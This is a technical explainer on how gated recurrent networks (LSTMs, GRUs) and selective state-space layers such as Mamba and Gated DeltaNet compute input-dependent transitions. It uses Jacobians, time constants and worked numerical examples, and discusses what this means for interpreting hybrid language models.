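# Input-dependent transition dynamics in gated recurrent networks and selective state-space models

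## Recurrent networks as systems driven by input

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time. At each step, it combines the current element with a vector called its state, which it carries over from the previous step, to produce the next state. An earlier element can affect how the network processes a later one only through this state. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), gated recurrent units (GRUs) and selective state-space models such as Mamba all work this way. They also compute part of the update rule from the current input, so the rule changes from one element to the next.

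This complicates the question of whether a trained network's weights or its input text determine the path its state follows. Both do, so it is more useful to ask which features of the path would stay the same if the text changed. This question has an exact answer for one class of linear systems. Much of the analysis of recurrent networks borrows from that class, although LSTMs, GRUs and Mamba all lie outside it.

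### The update map and its derivatives

Write h_t for the state after step t and x_t for the input at that step. A recurrent network is then the repeated use of one map F:

h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)

The weights are the numbers inside F, which training sets and which then stay the same for every text. In a single-layer model, x_t stands for a token, a word or a piece of a word. In a deep language model, x_t is the output of the layer below, which may already depend on earlier tokens, so repeating one word does not necessarily hold a layer's input constant.

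Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, define the state as the variables that, together with the present input, determine the future without the full history. If two texts leave a network in the same state, the network will respond identically to the same later input. The transition is the map from the old state to the new one at a given step, with that step's input held fixed.

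F is usually nonlinear, and the standard way to study it is to approximate it near some chosen state h_e and input x_e:

h_t ≈ F(h_e, x_e) + J_rec (h_{t-1} − h_e) + J_inp (x_t − x_e)

The recurrent Jacobian J_rec is the matrix of derivatives of the new state with respect to the old state. It describes how a small disturbance to the state affects the next state. The input Jacobian J_inp holds the derivatives of the new state with respect to the input and describes how strongly a change in the input moves the state. Both depend on the point (h_e, x_e) at which they are evaluated.

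The eigenvalues of J_rec give the rates of decay. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue λ is the factor. (Eigenvalues can be complex, in which case the state also rotates, and the size |λ| gives the rate.) If the same matrix acts at every step, a disturbance along the eigenvector has shrunk by |λ|^k after k steps. Setting |λ|^k equal to e^(−k/τ) turns the eigenvalue into a time constant, measured in tokens:

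τ = 1 / |log|λ||

with the natural logarithm. For a decaying direction, τ is the number of tokens after which about 37% of a disturbance remains. An eigenvalue of 0.9 gives 9.5 tokens, 0.99 gives about 100, and 0.999 about 1,000, so small differences near 1 matter a great deal.

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, computed these time constants for an LSTM they trained to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative. With the input set to zero, the slowest direction had a time constant of roughly 1,000 tokens and the next two roughly 100. By the end of an average review, about 175 words, the slowest direction keeps about 84% of the first word's effect on it, the next two keep about 17% each, and the rest keep less, so very few directions can carry evidence from the start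 of a review to its end.

### Where weights and input separate exactly

Suppose that the update is linear and that its matrices never change:

h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t

Such a system is time-invariant. After n steps, repeated substitution gives

h_n = A^n h_0 + A^(n−1) B x_1 + … + A B x_{n-1} + B x_n

The first term is the contribution of the initial state, which decays if every eigenvalue of A has magnitude less than 1. Each remaining term comes from one input and depends on that input's value and how long ago it arrived, but not on the other inputs.

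For example, suppose the state has a single component, with A = 0.9, B = 1 and h_0 = 10, and the inputs are 2, 0 and −1. The initial state contributes 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 to h_3, the first input 0.9² × 2 = 1.62, the second nothing and the third −1, so h_3 = 7.91. If the first input were 5, its contribution would be 4.05 and the other contributions would not change.

The weight-fixed dynamics are the path the state follows when the input is held at a constant c. Once c and the starting state are chosen, the weights determine this whole path. The input-driven dynamics are the difference between the actual path and this one. In the linear case, that difference is the sum of the terms A^(n−t) B (x_t − c), which does not depend on h_0. In the example, changing c moves the value at which the state comes to rest, 10c, but leaves the decay factor at 0.9.

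Gu and Dao (2023) point out in *Mamba* that a time-invariant layer with output C h_t is equivalent to a convolution. The fixed list CB, CAB, CA²B and so on gives the layer's response to an input from the current step, one step ago, two steps ago and so on. This is ideal for interpretation because the list describes the layer completely and can be written down without looking at any text.

### A tanh network already departs from this

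The simplest nonlinear recurrent network passes a weighted sum through the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that flattens out at −1 and 1:

h_t = tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t)

The recurrent Jacobian of a tanh network is the weight matrix W with each row multiplied by the slope of tanh for that unit, which is 1 minus the square of the unit's new value. The slope is 1 when the unit is at zero and close to 0 when the unit is near -1 or 1. Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues (2020), in *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks*, derive the same structure for a broader family of networks, with a diagonal matrix of slopes that depends on the current state and input.

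Near zero, a unit with W = 0.9 and U = 1 has a Jacobian of 0.9 and a time constant of 9.5 tokens, as in the linear example. If an input of 2 arrives while the state is zero, the unit jumps to 0.964. Although W is unchanged, the Jacobian falls to 0.064 and the corresponding time constant to about a third of a token.

The effects of separate inputs also no longer add up. If the unit starts at zero and receives an input of 0.5, that input raises the state after two steps by 0.393 when the next input is 0, but by only 0.020 when the next input is 2. In a linear unit with the same weight, the increase would be 0.45 in both cases. One can still run the network on a constant input and subtract that path from the real one, but the difference now depends on the starting state and on how the inputs combine, so it describes only one particular run.

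The input can also change how many stable paths the network has. Researchers have often required a reliable recurrent network to have the echo state property, which means that a given input sequence brings its state to the same path from any starting point. Ceni and colleagues generalise this with an "echo index", which counts the stable responses that coexist under a given input sequence, and they show that the index can change with the input while the weights stay fixed. In one of their small examples, a unit has a recurrent weight of 1.5 and receives an input that switches between 0.15 and −0.15. If the input is held at 0.15, the unit has two stable resting values, near 0.91 and −0.75, and which one it reaches depends on where it starts. A constant input above about 0.21 removes the lower value. They also prove that sufficiently large inputs generally leave a single stable response, provided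 that the inputs keep away from directions to which some unit is insensitive. Large inputs push the units onto the flat parts of their activation curves, where differences between states shrink.

### What a gate adds

Recurrent networks had input-dependent transitions before they had gates. In a tanh network, these transitions are a by-product of saturation. A unit shortens its memory by moving towards one of its limits, so it cannot change how much it retains without also changing the value it stores. A gate lets the network control retention separately. It is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that the network computes at each step and uses to scale the old state, the new content or the output. Training adjusts the weights that produce this number, so the network can learn which inputs should preserve the memory and which should clear it.

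Gu and Dao illustrate the need for input-dependent dynamics with a task called selective copying, in which the model must reproduce, in order, a few tokens scattered among filler tokens. A time-invariant layer can do this with a fixed delay if the spacing is constant. When the spacing is random, no fixed list of responses works, because the layer must treat each token according to what it is. Gu and Dao therefore compute the step size, the write vector, and the read vector from the current input. The step size sets both how far the state decays and how strongly the input enters. The write vector selects the parts of the state that the input enters, and the read vector selects the parts that the output uses.

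The result is a time-varying linear system. It is still linear in its state, and its expansion resembles the earlier one:

h_n = (A_n … A_1) h_0 + the sum over t of (A_n … A_{t+1}) B_t x_t

Despite the similar form, each A_t now depends on x_t. The first term, which depended only on the weights and the initial state in the time-invariant system, therefore also depends on the whole text. With a retention factor of 0.9 at each of three steps, an initial value of 10 contributes 7.29 to the final state. If the second token lowers the factor at its step to 0.1, the same initial value contributes 0.81. Subtracting the initial state's contribution therefore no longer separates out a term fixed by the weights and the initial state.

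### From the LSTM to hybrid language models

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM in 1997. It had gates for writing to and reading from a memory cell, but the cell carried its content forward undiminished. In 2000, Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins added the forget gate, which lets the network scale down the old content at each step. Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues introduced the GRU, a simpler gated design, in 2014.

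The structured state-space models that followed gave up input-dependent transitions for speed, because a layer with constant matrices can process a whole training sequence at once as a convolution. Mamba restored them in December 2023. Gu and Dao gave up the convolution and instead sped up the recurrence with an algorithm that computes it in parallel and keeps the large intermediate states in the fastest part of a graphics processor's memory.

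Some of the largest open language models now contain layers of this kind. Lahoti, Li and colleagues note in *Mamba-3* (2026) that developers have built Mamba-2 and a related gated linear layer, Gated DeltaNet, into large hybrids, which alternate such layers with softmax attention. Softmax attention, the mechanism of the Transformer, stores an entry for every past token and looks back over them all. Qwen3.5 has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer, and the Granite-4.0-H models that Zeng, Feng and Chen examined in *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) have only four attention layers out of 40. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses a gated linear recurrence called Kimi Delta Attention in 69 of its 93 layers. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, its successor K3.1 Pro, whose weights appeared in November 2026, keeps all 69. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*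 (2026) describes two more models that combine Mamba layers with attention.

### Why the split matters for interpretation

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that interpreting a hybrid model requires studying its recurrent layers as well as its attention layers. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, gave Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B the stored attention entries from one context and the recurrent state from another. Each context contained a small dictionary and an instruction to answer in a certain language. On at least 99% of items, the answer used the dictionary value from the context that supplied the attention entries and the language from the context that supplied the recurrent state. Zeng and colleagues found that a block of recurrent (Gated DeltaNet) layers in Qwen3.5-9B determines which dictionary entry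 the next attention layer retrieves. When they transplanted the block's output from a prompt about one key into a prompt about another, the model answered the first prompt's question in 97% to 99% of cases.

An interpreter may start from a recurrent network's weights and study how the network behaves under a neutral input. This can capture much of the computation but miss an important part of it. Maheswaranathan and colleagues analyzed sentiment networks at zero input, and the results suggested that the networks mostly add up positive and negative words, ignoring word order. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) then shuffled the words of the test reviews. Accuracy fell by about 4%, close to the level of a model that only counts words, so the network had been using word order. Words such as "not" move the state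 to a region where the input Jacobian is different, which changes the effect of the next word. A single Jacobian taken at a neutral resting state does not capture this change.

An analysis that starts from one text has the opposite weakness, because its results may not apply to other texts. A component of a selective layer might retain 90% of its content per token throughout one document but only 10% in another, since retention depends on both the weights and the text. Even within one text, a matrix measured at one point may be a poor approximation at the next. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, found that standard linear approximations drifted far from the real network when run forward for many steps, even though the method kept switching to the approximation around the nearest resting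 state. They could compare the approximation with the network only by restarting it from the network's true state at every step.

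## How LSTMs, GRUs and Mamba compute their transitions

LSTMs, GRUs and Mamba layers all multiply the old state by numbers that they recompute at each step. LSTMs and GRUs compute these numbers from the current input and the previous state, while Mamba layers use only their current input. This difference determines which methods of analysis are exact for each kind of layer and which are approximate.

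### The GRU

In the equations below, ⊙ means multiplication component by component, and σ is the sigmoid, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The matrices U multiply the previous state, the matrices W multiply the input, and the vectors b are constant offsets. Training sets all of them. Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020), in *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*, give the GRU update in this form:

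z_t = σ(U_z h_{t-1} + W_z x_t + b_z)

r_t = σ(U_r h_{t-1} + W_r x_t + b_r)

n_t = tanh(U_h (r_t ⊙ h_{t-1}) + W_h x_t + b_h)

h_t = z_t ⊙ h_{t-1} + (1 − z_t) ⊙ n_t

The vector n_t is the candidate, the new content that the network could store. The update gate z_t sets how much of the old state each component keeps, so a component with z = 0.9 keeps 90% of its old value and takes 10% of the candidate. Since the new state is a weighted average of the old state and the candidate, and the candidate lies between −1 and 1, a GRU state that starts in that range stays there.

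The reset gate r_t controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate. When r_t is near 0, the network computes the candidate almost as if the old state were zero. The old state can still pass through the update gate, so the network discards it only when both gates are near 0.

### The LSTM

An LSTM carries two vectors from step to step, a cell c_t and a hidden vector h_t, so its state in the strict sense is the pair. It has three gates:

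f_t = σ(U_f h_{t-1} + W_f x_t + b_f)

i_t = σ(U_i h_{t-1} + W_i x_t + b_i)

o_t = σ(U_o h_{t-1} + W_o x_t + b_o)

n_t = tanh(U_h h_{t-1} + W_h x_t + b_h)

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t-1} + i_t ⊙ n_t

h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

The forget gate f_t sets how much of each cell component is kept, and the input gate i_t sets how much of the candidate is added. The two gates are computed separately, so an LSTM can keep all of its cell state and still add to it. With both gates near 1, a cell component works as a running total and can grow well beyond 1, which a GRU component cannot do.

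The output gate o_t sets how much of the cell appears in h_t. It leaves the current cell alone, but all three gates at the next step read h_t, so the output gate affects the transition one step late. (A gate "reads" a quantity if that quantity appears inside its sigmoid.)

### The GRU's recurrent Jacobian

The update gate looks like a decay rate, and it is tempting to treat z_t as the answer to how long a GRU remembers. The recurrent Jacobian shows what this leaves out. Write z′ = z(1 − z) and r′ = r(1 − r) for the slopes of the two sigmoids and n′ = 1 − n² for the slope of the tanh, and let diag(v) be the diagonal matrix with v on its diagonal. Differentiating the update with respect to h_{t-1} gives a sum of four terms:

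| Term | Source |
|---|---|
| diag(z_t) | Direct retention of the old state |
| diag((1 − z_t) ⊙ n′_t) U_h diag(r_t) | The candidate path, scaled by the reset gate |
| diag((1 − z_t) ⊙ n′_t) U_h diag(h_{t-1} ⊙ r′_t) U_r | The reset gate's own dependence on the state |
| diag((h_{t-1} − n_t) ⊙ z′_t) U_z | The update gate's own dependence on the state |

If the gates did not read the state, U_r and U_z would be zero and only direct retention and the candidate path would remain.

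In a single GRU unit with h_{t-1} = 0.8, z = 0.9, r = 0.5, n = −0.5 and recurrent weights U_h = 1, U_r = 1 and U_z = 2, the derivative of h_t with respect to h_{t-1} is the sum of four terms. Direct retention contributes 0.9, the candidate path 0.0375, the reset gate's dependence on h_{t-1} 0.015, and the update gate's dependence (0.8 + 0.5) × 0.09 × 2 = 0.234. The total is about 1.19, so a small disturbance grows at this step even though the gate keeps only 90% of the old value. An increase in h_{t-1} raises z, which gives more weight to the stored 0.8 and less to the candidate's −0.5, so the new state rises further. With U_z = −2, the total falls to about 0.72. If that factor repeated at every step, the time constant would be about 3 tokens, compared with the 9.5 implied by z alone.

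The size of this correction depends on the gate's value. The slope z′ is 0.25 when the gate is at 0.5 and only 0.01 when it is at 0.99, so a gate close to either limit hardly responds to small changes in the state. The correction also disappears when h_{t-1} equals n_t, which happens at every fixed point because a state that the update leaves unchanged must equal its own candidate. A Jacobian taken at a fixed point therefore omits a term that may be large when the network processes real text. Can and colleagues conclude that the update gate does not affect where the fixed points lie, although it strongly affects how the network responds to disturbances around them.

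The same paper derives the eigenvalues of this Jacobian for large GRUs with random weights. Stronger recurrent weights into the update gate gather more eigenvalues near 1, so the network's state changes slowly along many directions. Stronger weights into the reset gate increase the magnitude of the largest eigenvalues. These results describe untrained networks, and training can move the eigenvalues.

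In an LSTM, the derivative of c_t with respect to c_{t-1}, holding h_{t-1} fixed, is exactly diag(f_t). The terms that involve the gates appear in the derivative with respect to h_{t-1}:

diag(c_{t-1} ⊙ f′_t) U_f + diag(n_t ⊙ i′_t) U_i + diag(i_t ⊙ n′_t) U_h

The forget gate is the cell's decay rate only if one ignores the cell's effect on the gates through h. This effect matters more when the cell holds large values, because c_{t-1} multiplies the forget gate's slope.

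### Mamba-1

A Mamba layer splits its input vector into channels and gives each channel its own small state, with N components. *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models* (2026) sets out the recurrence for one channel, which in the notation used here is

h_t = exp(Δ_t A) h_{t-1} + Δ_t B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

Here x_t is the channel's input, a single number, and y_t is the channel's output before a skip connection and an output gate. A is a diagonal matrix of negative numbers that are learned in training and do not depend on the input, so each of the N components is a mode with its own decay rate. The layer computes the step size Δ_t, the write vector B_t and the read vector C_t from its current input. All channels share B_t and C_t, but each has its own Δ_t. To keep the step size positive, the layer passes a weighted sum s of the input through the softplus function,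 log(1 + e^s).

In the transition exp(Δ_t A), A is a trained constant and the step size Δ_t depends on the input. By default, Gu and Dao initialize the diagonal of A to −1, −2, −3 and so on. With 16 modes and a step size of 0.01, the slowest mode retains 99.0% of its content per token and the fastest retains 85.2%, which gives time constants of 100 and 6.25 tokens. If a token raises the step size to 0.1, both time constants shrink tenfold, to 10 and 0.625 tokens, as if more time had passed between tokens, but their ratio stays at 16.

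The layer could also compute A from the input. Gu and Dao kept A constant because it affects the model only through the product Δ_t A, and they guessed that computing A from the input would perform about as well. Lahoti and colleagues later tried both versions in Mamba-3 and found that they performed similarly.

Unlike the gates of an LSTM, the output gate in a Mamba block multiplies the layer's output and not its state, so it cannot change what the layer stores. Gu and Dao's selective copying tests support this. A time-invariant layer scored 18.3% on its own and 56.4% inside a Mamba block with its output gate. The selective layer scored 97.0% without an output gate and 99.8% in the full block.

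### Mamba-2 and Mamba-3

Mamba-2, which Dao and Gu (2024) introduced in *Transformers are SSMs*, groups channels into heads and replaces the diagonal of A with one negative number a per head. The transition is then a single factor α_t = exp(Δ_t a):

h_t = α_t h_{t-1} + Δ_t B_t x_t

Every component of a head's state now decays at the same rate. Liang and Song (2026) point out in *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* that such a transition can shorten the stored state but cannot turn it. The state's direction can change only when something new is written to it.

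Mamba-3 adds a rotation. It groups the state into pairs of components and turns each pair through an angle that the layer computes from the input. It also writes each token in two portions, one at once and one at the following step. With the terms of Lahoti and colleagues' recurrence rearranged, the update is

h_t = α_t R_t (h_{t-1} + (1 − λ_t) Δ_t B_{t-1} x_{t-1}) + λ_t Δ_t B_t x_t

R_t contains the rotations, and λ_t is another input-dependent number between 0 and 1. With λ_t = 1 and the angles set to zero, the update reduces to Mamba-2's. If α_t = 0.9 and the angle is a quarter turn, a stored pair (1, 0) becomes (0, 0.9). The pair's length shrinks by a factor of α_t, as before, but its direction depends on the sum of the angles since it was written, which lets the layer track quantities such as whether a count is odd or even.

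With the two-part write, computing h_t in a Mamba-3 layer requires the previous token's write, B_{t-1} x_{t-1}, as well as h_{t-1} and the current input. Under the definition of the state used so far, the layer's state therefore includes both h_{t-1} and B_{t-1} x_{t-1}.

### Delta-rule layers

Gated DeltaNet keeps its state as a matrix S that stores associations between keys and values. A key is a vector that works as an address, and multiplying S by a key k retrieves the value stored there. At each token the layer computes a new key k_t and value v_t. Before it writes, it subtracts part of whatever S already holds at that key. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, combine this step, known as the delta rule, with a Mamba-2 style decay:

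S_t = α_t S_{t-1} (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

The numbers α_t and β_t lie between 0 and 1 and are computed from the input, and each key has length 1. Suppose S holds the value 6 at some key, and a token arrives with the same key, the value 2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.5. The stored value becomes 0.9 × 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.7. A value stored under a perpendicular key simply decays to 90% of its size. A delta-rule transition can therefore quickly clear one direction, which the current token selects.

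To test what each part contributes, Yang and colleagues had 1.3-billion-parameter models find one planted item in a text of about 4,000 tokens. The delta rule alone scored 99.0% in repetitive filler text, where there is little to forget, but only 18.6% in real essays, where the state fills up with other material. Mamba-2 scored 65.4% in the filler text and 56.2% in the essays. Gated DeltaNet scored over 91% in both.

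Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, compare several layers of this family. Kimi Delta Attention gives every component of the key its own decay factor. Their own layer also replaces β_t with two separate vectors, one for how much to erase and one for how much to write. They compute the decay as

α_t = exp(−exp(a) ⊙ softplus(W_f x_t + δ))

where a and δ are trained constants. This is Mamba's construction again, with a trained rate exp(a) multiplied by a step size that depends on the input.

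### Recovering a classical gate from a selective layer

The exponentials in Mamba look unlike the gates of a GRU, but a one-component selective layer reproduces a simple gate exactly. This is Theorem 1 of Gu and Dao's paper. Set N = 1, A = −1 and B = 1, and let Δ_t = softplus(s_t), where s_t is a weighted sum of the input plus a constant. Then

h_t = (1 − g_t) h_{t-1} + g_t x_t, with g_t = σ(s_t)

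For the proof, start with the transition:

exp(−Δ_t) = exp(−log(1 + e^(s_t))) = 1/(1 + e^(s_t)) = 1 − σ(s_t)

The write factor comes from the zero-order hold, a standard rule for turning a continuous-time equation into discrete steps by treating the input as constant during each step. The factor is (Δ_t A)⁻¹ (exp(Δ_t A) − 1) Δ_t B, which reduces to 1 − exp(−Δ_t) = σ(s_t) when A = −1 and B = 1. Substituting both factors into the recurrence gives the result.

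Note that g_t near 1 overwrites the state, so g_t corresponds to 1 − z_t in the GRU.

The theorem applies to the layer as the paper defines it, but the released code for Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 uses the simpler write factor Δ_t B_t, as Lahoti and colleagues note. With the theorem's settings, the transition in the released code is still 1 − σ(s_t), but the write factor is softplus(s_t) instead of σ(s_t). These write factors are close when the step is small. At s_t = −3, σ(s_t) is 0.047 and softplus(s_t) is 0.049. At s_t = 3, they are 0.95 and 3.05, and the update with softplus is no longer a weighted average. An interpreter can therefore read the transition of a released model as a forget gate, but cannot assume that the write factor is one minus that gate.

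The theorem also does not recover a full GRU, because the sum s_t has no h_{t-1} term and the new content is the input itself rather than a candidate that depends on the old state.

### Which gates read the state

Every layer described above uses trained matrices to compute gates, keys or step sizes from its input. The table lists the other quantities in each update and where they come from.

| Layer | Trained constants | From the layer's input | From the previous state |
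|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Gate and candidate biases | Input part of all three gates and the candidate | Recurrent part of all three gates and the candidate |
| GRU | Gate and candidate biases | Input part of both gates and the candidate | Recurrent part of both gates and the candidate |
| Mamba-1 | Diagonal A, with one rate per mode | Δ_t, B_t, C_t | Nothing |
| Mamba-2 | One rate a per head | Δ_t, B_t, C_t | Nothing |
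| Mamba-3 | Biases added to B_t and C_t | A_t, Δ_t, λ_t, rotation angles, B_t, C_t | Nothing |
| Gated DeltaNet | Scale and offset of the decay | α_t, β_t, key, value, query | Nothing, although the amount erased is proportional to what S holds |

Like a GRU, a delta-rule layer reads its state before writing to it. The value it retrieves, S_{t-1} k_t, is linear in the state, and the layer subtracts this value without passing it through a sigmoid. Doubling S_{t-1} therefore doubles the amount erased but leaves the fraction erased unchanged, whereas doubling the state in a GRU changes the fraction.

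The inputs to a Mamba or delta-rule layer determine all its transitions, and each step is an affine map (linear plus a constant) of the form h → A_t h + b_t. If two copies of the layer start in different states and receive the same inputs, the gap between their states after n steps is A_n … A_1 times the initial gap. The layer's recurrent Jacobian is A_t, which a researcher can record exactly in one pass through the text. It gives the exact effect of both large and small disturbances to the state.

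In a GRU, the token alone does not determine the transition, because the update gate also depends on the previous state. For example, a unit with U_z = 4 may receive a token for which the rest of the gate's argument is zero. If the previous state is 0.5, the gate is σ(2) = 0.88 and the unit keeps most of its content. If the previous state is −0.5, the same token gives a gate of σ(−2) = 0.12 and the unit discards most of its content.

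Designers removed the gates' dependence on the previous state for speed. Applying the affine map for step 1 and then the one for step 2 gives another affine map, with matrix A_2 A_1 and constant A_2 b_1 + b_2. A computer can therefore combine steps 1 and 2 while it combines steps 3 and 4, and then merge the results. A GRU's steps cannot be combined this way because the map for step 2 is unknown until step 1 has produced a state. Yang and colleagues give this as the reason modern forget gates depend only on the input.

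### Context that arrives through the input

A Mamba layer is linear in its state once its input is fixed, but in a deep model that input already depends on earlier tokens. *Sessa* (2026) makes this explicit by writing the coefficients of Mamba-type recurrences as functions of the whole sequence so far. Even in the first layer of Mamba-1, Δ_t, B_t and C_t depend on the last few positions, because each channel passes through a short convolution before the recurrence. In Gated DeltaNet, the keys, values and queries pass through such a convolution, but α_t and β_t do not.

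When one Mamba layer sits on top of another, the upper layer's step size depends on the lower layer's output, which depends on the lower layer's state. A disturbance to the lower state can therefore change how much the upper layer forgets. This effect has the same form as the update-gate term in the GRU's Jacobian, except that it acts between layers instead of within one. The two states together do not follow a linear rule, even though each layer's state does when its input is held fixed.

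When the text is fixed, this influence runs only from lower layers to higher ones. The derivative of each layer's new state with respect to its own previous state is still its recorded A_t, and the extra terms link lower states to higher ones. In a GRU, the gates read the layer's previous state and control how it is updated, which forms a loop within a single layer. A stack of Mamba layers forms a comparable loop only when it generates text, because each token it produces becomes input to the bottom layer.

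Recorded transitions therefore show exactly how a layer carried its content forward on the text it read, but not what the layer would have done if an earlier word had been different. That word may have influenced the later step sizes through the layers below.

### Feeding the state back into the selection

Some recent designs put the state back into the gate. Zattra, Baggio and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Selective State Space Models*, argue that a gate driven by the token alone is too limited, because identical tokens can play different roles. In the number 111.11, every digit is the same token but has a different place value. Their model, COFFEE, computes its gate from the previous state. For one component with a trained constant a and a trained weight w, the update is

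δ_t = σ(w h_{t-1})

h_t = (1 + a δ_t) h_{t-1} + δ_t x_t

When the gate depends on the state, the recurrent Jacobian is 1 + a δ_t + δ_t (1 − δ_t) w (a h_{t-1} + x_t), where the final term comes from that dependence. The input text alone no longer determines the transitions, so a computer cannot combine the steps before it knows the states. COFFEE reduces this problem by making each component's gate depend only on that component, which keeps the Jacobian diagonal. Fast iterative methods can then solve for all the states of a sequence at once by starting from a guess and correcting it.

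In *Where Should a Gate Look?*, the same group (Zattra, Baggio and colleagues, 2026) later examined how much this feedback adds by comparing otherwise identical layers on the induction-head task. In this task, a special trigger token appears twice in a sequence, and the model must output the token that followed its first appearance. They prove that a state-gated layer with a single component can solve the task for any vocabulary and any sequence length. They also prove that no single-component layer of the form h_t = a(x_t) h_{t-1} + b(x_t), with every a(x_t) between −1 and 1, can solve it by thresholding the final state, even with a vocabulary of three tokens and sequences of length five.

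The construction for the state-gated layer uses the first trigger to open the gate. In an example with a = −1, w = 1 and an initial state of −10, ordinary tokens are represented by numbers near −50 and the trigger by 10 million. The gate starts at about 0.00005, so ordinary tokens barely move the state, but the trigger is large enough to raise the state to about 444. This opens the gate fully, and the next token, say −50, replaces the state. The gate is then so nearly shut that a second trigger has no visible effect, and the layer outputs −50. The two identical triggers have opposite effects, which is impossible with a gate that depends only on the input. The construction proves that such a solution exists, but not that training will find one or that it would survive rounding errors.

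In trained layers with eight components per input feature, the input-gated version scored 0.5% on the task, Mamba's selective layer 2.0%, the state-gated version 84%, and a version whose gate read both the input and the state 99.6%. Adding a trained offset to the state-gated version lowered its average score to 33%. It still reached 99% when training continued from a model without the offset, so the layer could represent the solution, but the solution was hard to find through training. Input gating did better than state gating on selective copying with five items, where the token alone is enough to tell whether it matters. With the offset, input gating scored 77%, state gating 28% and the combination 97%.

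These results concern the recurrence alone, and full Mamba models are less limited than the one-component theorem might suggest. The convolution and stacked layers can supply the context that the gate lacks, such as whether the preceding token was the trigger. Gu and Dao trained a two-layer Mamba on 256-token sequences in a similar task, and it solved sequences of a million tokens perfectly.

### Two tokens whose effects do not separate

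Even without state feedback, input-dependent gates prevent an interpreter from giving each token its own fixed contribution. The one-component layer of Theorem 1 is enough to show this:

h_t = (1 − g_t) h_{t-1} + g_t x_t

In a Mamba layer, the gate depends on the whole input vector and the content x_t on one channel of it, so two tokens can have the same content and different gates. Let the state start at 0. The first token has a gate of 0.5 and a content of either 4 or 8, so it leaves the state at 2 or 4. The second token has a content of 1 and a gate of either 0.1 or 0.9, which correspond to step sizes of 0.105 and 2.303. The final states are:

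| | Second token has gate 0.1 | Second token has gate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| First token has content 4 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| First token has content 8 | 3.7 | 1.3 |

If the final state were the sum of one number for the first token and another for the second, changing the first token would have the same effect in both columns. Instead, it adds 1.8 in one column and 0.2 in the other, so no such sum can reproduce this table.

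As with the tanh network, the dynamics can't be divided into a weight-fixed part and an input-driven part, because the part attributed to the input depends on the starting state. Suppose the constant input is the token with content 1 and gate 0.1. After two steps, the state is 0.19 if it started at 0 and 8.29 if it started at 10. If the second token's gate is changed to 0.9, the state ends at 0.91 or 1.81, respectively. The difference attributed to the input is therefore +0.72 when the state starts at 0 and −6.48 when it starts at 10.

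In Mamba, once the second token is known, the first token's effect on the final state is still proportional to what it wrote. With a second gate of 0.1, 90% of the first token's write remains, so a write of 2 contributes 1.8 and a write of 4 contributes 3.6. Someone interpreting the model can record the gates for a particular text and list each token's exact contribution, but the list is valid only for that text.

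A gate that depends on the state removes this too. In the earlier example, the second token had a gate of 0.1, so it kept 90% of the state, and the argument of the keep gate was 2.2. If the stored value is now subtracted from that argument, it becomes 0.2 when the first token has left 2 in the state and −1.8 when it has left 4. The layer then keeps 55% of the state in the first case and 14% in the second, and the final states are 1.55 and 1.42. Doubling what the first token wrote has lowered the final state, although the second token is the same in both cases.

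## When the input changes only the speed of the dynamics

In some networks, the weights fix the path the state follows, and the input changes the transitions only through a gate that sets how fast the state moves along it. Someone interpreting such a network could work out the path from the weights alone, and would need the text only to find out how far the state had travelled. This description is exact for the decay in one channel of a Mamba-1 layer and roughly right for a GRU's update gate, but other mechanisms in the same families of layers don't fit it.

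### Why absorbing changes of speed requires a gate

In *Can Recurrent Neural Networks Warp Time?*, Tallec and Ollivier (2018) derived gates by asking what a network needs to handle changes in the speed of its input. If a network handles a stream of input correctly, and the same stream is then slowed down, sped up or interrupted by pauses, the network should pass through the same states as before, only at different times.

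They start from a continuous-time version of the tanh network:

dh/dt = tanh(U h(t) + W x(t) + b) − h(t)

A single step of length 1 along this equation gives back the ordinary network, h_t = tanh(U h_{t-1} + W x_t + b). Now let c(t) be the point in the original stream that the altered stream has reached at time t. The function c can be any smooth function that always increases. The network now receives x(c(t)), and its state should be k(t) = h(c(t)). By the chain rule,

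dk/dt = c′(t) [tanh(U k(t) + W x(c(t)) + b) − k(t)]

The weights U, W and b are the same as before. The only addition is the factor c′(t), the current speed of the stream, and an ordinary tanh network has nothing that could supply it. If the speed is a constant α, one trainable constant is enough. For example, a stream that delivers a new character every 10 steps has α = 0.1, and the network should take about 10 steps to forget. If the speed varies unpredictably, the network has to estimate it from what it has read. Writing g_t for this estimate and again taking a step of length 1 gives

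h_t = (1 − g_t) h_{t-1} + g_t tanh(U h_{t-1} + W x_t + b)

This network is a GRU whose reset gate stays at 1 and whose update gate is z_t = 1 − g_t. The derivation shows that networks of this form must have a gate if the altered network is to pass through the same states as the original. Tallec and Ollivier call this property "quasi-invariance" because a gate of limited size can estimate only some patterns of speed.

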